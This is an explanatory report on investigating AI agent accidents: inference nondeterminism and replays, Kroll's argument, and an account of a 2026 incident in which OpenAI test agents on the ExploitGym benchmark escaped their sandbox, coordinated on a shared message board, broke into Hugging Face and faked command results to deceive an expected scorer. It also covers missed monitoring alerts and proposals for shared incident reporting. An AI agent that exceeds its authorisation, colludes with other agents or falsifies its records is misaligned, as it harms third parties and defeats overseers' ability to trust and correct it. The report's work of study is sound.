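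Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

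A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch size affects how the software divides long sums among the processor's cores, and therefore the order in which numbers are added. As a result, the same request can produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This usually doesn't change the output, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can decide which one ranks first.

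The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". For an agent, such a small difference can grow, because each output becomes part of the next input and may lead to a different tool call.

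The lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch. All 1,000 texts came out the same, but the new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new software and 42 with an improved version, about 60 per cent longer than the standard. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a second deterministic system built on this work.

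The guarantee holds only for the same hardware and software, because a different type of processor or a new software version may add the numbers in another order.

### What a replay needs

For an exact replay of the theatre's payment, someone would need to have kept the following:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The weights, at the same numerical precision | A later version of the model may behave differently |
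| The software that ran the model, and the type of processor | Both can change the order of addition |
| The settings, including temperature and random seed | They determine how the software picks each token |
| The full input at every step | The harness may have shortened or rearranged the conversation |
| The result of every tool call | The email or web page may have changed since |

The vendor can keep the last three, but normally only the model's supplier has the first two. Customers of a commercial service also cannot choose how the supplier batches their requests. The batch is part of what produced the output, but a trace does not contain it. If the supplier was not running deterministic software at the time, nobody can later guarantee an exact repeat.

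To find out why the agent paid, investigators mainly need to know how its behaviour changes when the input changes. They can learn that from many approximate replays, without an exact repeat. An exact repeat would still help them show that a disputed log is genuine, because the recorded model should produce the recorded output.

### Changing one thing at a time

The theatre's investigators could run the payment step 100 times with the original input and 100 times without the bookkeeping agent's answer. If the model requested the payment in 92 of the first 100 runs and 11 of the second 100, the answer made a large difference, and the vendor should look at how the model treats confirmations from other agents. If the numbers were 92 and 90, the answer hardly mattered. The investigators could also test the effect of moving the rule about new accounts closer to the end of the input, or of replacing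 the new account number with the old one.

Investigators can rerun the same language model that was involved in an accident as often as they like, changing one part of its input to see whether it acts differently. A flight recording does not allow this. The NTSB could test different rudder movements for USAir 427 only in a simulation. Nobody can rerun a dead pilot's last minute with one warning removed, which is partly why disputes over what a pilot intended can go on for decades.

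If two influences were each enough to produce the payment, removing either one alone would change nothing, and investigators using this method might wrongly clear both. The invented case of Rose's care robot had a similar problem because its failures overlapped. Investigators can address this by removing influences in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of influences.

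Replays can also miss rare behaviour. If the model makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) that 100 replays will not show it. Investigators can partly avoid this problem by having the model calculate the probability of the recorded action, given the recorded text before it, and comparing that probability under different inputs. But this method holds the chain of thought fixed, and a changed input might have led to a different one.

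The tool results cause the most trouble when replaying long tasks. As long as the model makes the same calls as before, investigators can feed it the recorded replies. If a changed input leads it to send the bookkeeping agent a new question, the trace contains no reply to use. Investigators then have to run a copy of that agent or invent a reply, and everything after that point depends partly on their choice. Testing a single step is therefore more reliable than replaying a whole task.

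### Kroll's argument

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll would consider much of this search misdirected. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that calling a computer system inscrutable confuses a tool with the people who chose to use it. Somebody decided what the system was for, rejected alternatives, tested it and judged it good enough. Those decisions can be documented even if nobody can follow the computation, and Kroll thinks they matter more than an explanation of each output. He warns that such explanations can be "just-so" stories, which people may believe because a machine produced them. The hint experiments have since provided good evidence for this warning.

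His approach works well for part of the theatre's case. With a record of who designed the harness's payment check, and why they thought testing the amount was enough, investigators would know what to fix without needing to know anything about the network. In the Tempe crash, too, some of the most useful evidence concerned Uber's decisions, such as the decision to delay emergency braking.

Kroll also claims that "any lack of reproducibility is due to poor engineering practices", because computers are deterministic and even random choices can be made repeatable. The work on deterministic inference largely supports this. Outputs varied because of how engineers had written the software, and they could remove the variation. But "poor engineering" is too harsh for a design that served the same requests in 26 seconds instead of 42. Giving up reproducibility for speed is reasonable for a chatbot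 but questionable for an agent that spends other people's money. Kroll's claim is also about what builders can do, and the theatre cannot make its supplier's service reproducible. This fits his view that opacity usually reflects who has power over a system.

The argument is weaker where a system departs from its documented design. Kroll's example of a well-specified property is that a pilot's use of a control should always produce a certain response in the aircraft's control surfaces. Boeing intended this for the 737's rudder, but it took years of tests to discover that the valve could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command.

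With neural networks this happens more often, because much of their behaviour comes from training and appears in no specification. OpenAI has Astra's weights, training records and test results, and no outsider was hiding anything from it, yet when it released the model it was still investigating why Astra had gained so much control over its chain of thought. Kroll could answer that OpenAI still chose to release Astra and published its reasons, so others can hold it to them. Those reasons are a good basis for judging the release, but for an accident involving one payment or one deleted file, investigators would still have to run the model again and see what changes the result.

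## The 2026 agent incidents and the proposal for shared investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside researchers later studied more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of these transcripts after the attack, so the researchers could not rerun it and had to work from the records, as air accident investigators do.

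The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into test software through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test programs are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving each other messages in a shared software store, found a way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

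### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company published the disclosure on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Its evidence pointed to an autonomous agent system but did not identify the model (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

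OpenAI had records of the agents' activity but had not connected them to the attack. According to its incident report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

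The companies could match their records because the same identifiers appeared in both. But the match also depended on OpenAI contacting Hugging Face, which could not search OpenAI's logs. Without those logs, Hugging Face might never have learned what the agents were trying to do.

### Why the counts differ

Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 recorded events, and its timeline of 27 July has about 17,600 actions by the intruder, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The timeline starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment, two days before they ran anything on Hugging Face's servers. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

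In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted agents and messages instead. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Messages between agents never reached Hugging Face, so its count would not include them.

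The raw copy of the board contains about 1.2 million entries, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The main records look like this:

| Record | Holder | Size | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's actions, 9–13 July | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | No reasoning, and no sign of which model was acting |
| Main message board | OpenAI | Over 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
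| Agents' transcripts, with chains of thought | OpenAI | About 1,300 | Missing parts, no exact times for actions, some false results |

Two discrepancies remain, though neither changes the overall account. Hugging Face wrote of "tens of thousands" of automated actions but called its log of 17,000 events complete, so either the phrase was imprecise or some actions were not recorded. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.

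### Missing and false entries

To test how complete their data was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that created each one. The model found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the probable author but not the action. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30 per cent.

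Resets caused some of the gaps. When an agent's software environment reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and the latest part of its transcript disappeared, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote that it had seen its own messages there and did not remember sending them. Without the board, nobody could have known what was missing from that transcript.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The researchers looked for places where the real time happened to appear, for example in a website's reply to an agent, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so the researchers could check the method. The Potomac investigators had faced a similar problem with the helicopter's recorder.

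Some transcript entries were false. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so some found ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, or to change the result. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain such entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" apparently returned "SPOOFTEST".

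The agents had interfered with the software that carried out commands and reported the results, so the log stored a false report exactly as it received it. A hash chain cannot expose this because the agents had not edited the stored transcript. Investigators would need a separate record of what the machine actually ran, made somewhere the agents could not control.

All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the agents setting them up. The researchers could not rule out subtler false entries. They also could not rule out changes to the message board, because agents had gained administrator access to the system behind it by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages but did not see any succeed.

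There is less evidence from before the attack. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a new, empty software store, so an earlier message board was no longer available there. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, but the outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the switch.

### Using AI models to read the logs

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read all the material by hand. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

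Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, after OpenAI switched off the filters that had initially blocked their work. The model searched the full set of transcripts 12 times, each time for a particular behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. It made some serious mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of one draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

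GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reviewer because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on it. The researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Running the same searches with another company's model would be a useful check, if OpenAI let that model read the transcripts.

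Without AI help, most of the evidence would have gone unread, and the researchers think an investigation of this size would have been infeasible in the time they had. They have less confidence in this investigation's findings than in those of simpler cases that people can check by hand.

### What the transcripts revealed about motive

Hugging Face could infer part of the agents' purpose from their actions. In its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it called the intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". Adrien Carreira, who contributed to the timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The transcripts broadly support both conclusions, but they also revealed things that Hugging Face could not have inferred from the actions.

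Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had their model examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main purpose was learning about the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and obtaining solutions or transcripts for roughly 30 per cent.

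The agents already had a method for calculating the flag for any task. They assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they did not submit the calculated ones. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks. Much of the attack on Hugging Face therefore resulted from a false assumption, which a log of actions alone would not have shown. The assumption also appears in messages on the board, so this finding does not depend only on the chains of thought.

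The transcripts also show that some agents recognized the attack was not part of their task, contradicting Fortune, which suggested in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

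The researchers did not have time to check the model's classification of motives carefully, and their finding that agents often recognised the attack as out of scope came from a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts. Their finding that agents rarely wrote about hiding from people is weaker evidence, because a chain of thought can omit something that influences what the model does.

The companies revised their public accounts as they learned more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that one edit replaced a stronger claim about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. It argues that dated corrections are useful because they record what an organisation knew at each stage.

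### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited the outside researchers and agreed to let them describe the terms of their access:

- The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the message boards that agents had used since May, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.
- It addressed seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, or how training had produced the behaviour.
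- The researchers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

OpenAI was also generous in some respects. It had planned for two days of work at its offices but allowed six, over three visits, and the researchers spoke to nine of its staff in some depth. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report points out.

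The researchers learned only on their third visit, after OpenAI had supplied the larger set of transcripts, that agents had successfully falsified command results. If the investigation had ended after two days, its report would have omitted one of the main facts about the reliability of the evidence.

The researchers also acknowledge that they worried a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their candour is welcome, but an investigator should not have to consider whether a finding will prevent it from investigating the next accident.

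### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's own report covers some of what the outside investigation left out, including several earlier signs of trouble:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
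| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic made the software store unavailable, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI replaced the store, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research systems | OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests |

The leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

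OpenAI linked its agents to the activity on Hugging Face's servers nine days after they first ran commands there. The logs existed throughout, so missing data does not explain the delay. As in the Air Canada case, the right people found out late, but most of OpenAI's logs survived.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a draft scheme to let companies learn from each other's AI incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) calls it the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and invites comments. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that had formed a week earlier, made the proposal. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*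 (2026).

The alliance argues that companies usually investigate AI incidents internally, so others cannot learn from them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes the foundation as saying that no widely adopted framework exists for sharing such failures in confidence. Under SAFE, organisations would report security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses through a confidential channel. The alliance would look for common causes, notify affected organisations and publish recommendations.

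Members would also have to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would have to meet deadlines too, such as 72 hours for notifying customers (Cybersecurity Dive).

The duty to preserve records could matter more than the deadline. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected the two cases and told the public the next day, well within 72 hours. Most of the delay came earlier, when staff had warnings but did not recognise their importance, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period.

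Reporting near misses could have helped. On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of the software store about a flaw that the agents had exploited, as companies commonly do with security flaws. But other AI developers would not learn from a flaw report that agents given impossible tasks may start working together to get around their restrictions. Companies could share that kind of warning through SAFE, provided they recognised the incident as a near miss.

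SAFE follows NASA's aviation reporting scheme in collecting confidential reports, including reports of near misses, but it takes them from organisations, whereas NASA takes them from individuals. The team that noticed the message board in May would presumably have had to persuade its own company to report it, so the warning would have had to pass through the same management that later missed its importance. A channel for individuals could avoid this problem by letting staff report directly.

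The other difference is legal protection. Pilots who report to NASA can escape some penalties. A private alliance like SAFE can promise confidentiality, but it cannot waive a government fine or stop a court from demanding a report, so a company that expects a lawsuit may report little or nothing. Lawmakers or regulators would have to provide this protection.

### Comparison with an air accident inquiry

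SAFE is mainly a way to share lessons, and it would not replace an investigation into what happened at OpenAI. The main differences are these:

| | Air accident inquiry | Outside investigation at OpenAI | SAFE as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A public agency decides what to investigate | OpenAI invited the researchers and agreed the questions with them | An industry alliance analyses its members' reports |
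| Access | Investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence | OpenAI decided which data to supply | Members must disclose certain incidents |
| Protection of evidence | Law restricts the use and release of recordings | OpenAI controlled the data and could redact the report | A confidential channel, without protection from the courts |
| Publication | The agency publishes findings and recommendations | The researchers published after OpenAI's redactions | The alliance publishes recommendations |

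The investigation at OpenAI was faster than many air inquiries. Its report appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. The Air India inquiry had still not published a final report by then, more than 14 months after the crash. Public control does not guarantee independence either, as critics of that inquiry have argued.

The outside researchers' investigation differed most from an air accident inquiry in the questions it covered. An air accident inquiry can examine oversight and management, as the NTSB did after the Potomac collision. The corresponding questions about OpenAI are why its safeguards failed, why staff let the tests continue after the June alert, and whether its remedies are adequate. OpenAI answered some of these itself and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. The outside researchers had the most freedom to publish, but they had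 agreed not to examine these questions.

### Official proposals

In the United States, official discussion in 2026 covered both information sharing and formal incident reporting. In slides for a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the US government's standards institute, NIST, defines incident reporting as formal notice to a designated government body. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that combining the two can produce rules that are hard to enforce and discourage cooperation.

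SAFE combines elements of both, since it asks for trust and confidentiality but also imposes deadlines. That may be sensible for a voluntary alliance, but it would be a problem if companies treated a confidential report to the alliance as a substitute for telling the government.

Broader federal proposals appeared in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a framework that OpenAI published on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. In the same period, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. All of these came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not reflect its lessons.

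After the attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training and deployment led to the behaviour. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review these investigations, The Decoder reports. This would cover more than the investigation at OpenAI did, but a company could still refuse.

### The case for a statutory investigator

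A statutory investigator would be a public body with the legal power to demand evidence after serious incidents. The Hugging Face case gives good reasons to create one. Such a body would not have needed another invitation, and it could have obtained both companies' logs without waiting for either to recognise the connection. It could also have ordered OpenAI to preserve the old message board and the model's weights, and decided for itself whether to examine the warnings in May and June.

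The power to preserve weights is especially useful for AI. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just attacked another company, but it kept encrypted copies in restricted storage, so investigators could in principle run the model later in a secure environment. They could test, for instance, whether agents still joined the attack after learning that no scorer would read their transcripts. Nobody outside OpenAI currently has the right to require such a test.

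Before the report was published, OpenAI removed details about the model's training, the size of the agents' budgets and the timing of resets, some of which could help competitors. But the outside researchers read transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and still published a detailed account. This suggests that trade secrets are a reason to limit what investigators publish rather than what they can see. An investigator would need strong security, because its files would hold valuable secrets and could help someone repeat an attack.

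**User privacy.** The agents in this case were running tests, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face's log was more sensitive because it contained stolen credentials. A personal assistant's failure could raise harder privacy problems, since its transcript might include someone's emails, medical details and messages from people who had never used the product. The law could limit investigators to the relevant parts and keep those parts private, much as it restricts cockpit recordings. Investigators would still need to see more than they published, and some users would reasonably object.

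The outside researchers used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis in six days. A public body would also have to pay for staff, secure computers and a way to run large models, and it should not depend on the company under investigation for its main analytical tool. It could not investigate every incident, as METR had already documented dozens of others across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. A workable law would reserve full investigations for serious harm or unusually informative near misses and leave the rest to companies, as aviation does.

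Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI had shut down the model and removed the software store from the research environment involved. An investigation that took two years might describe systems that no longer existed. This is a strong reason to publish interim findings quickly, but a weaker reason not to have an investigator, because tests can still contain impossible tasks after a company changes its model, and staff can still dismiss an alert from a new monitoring system.
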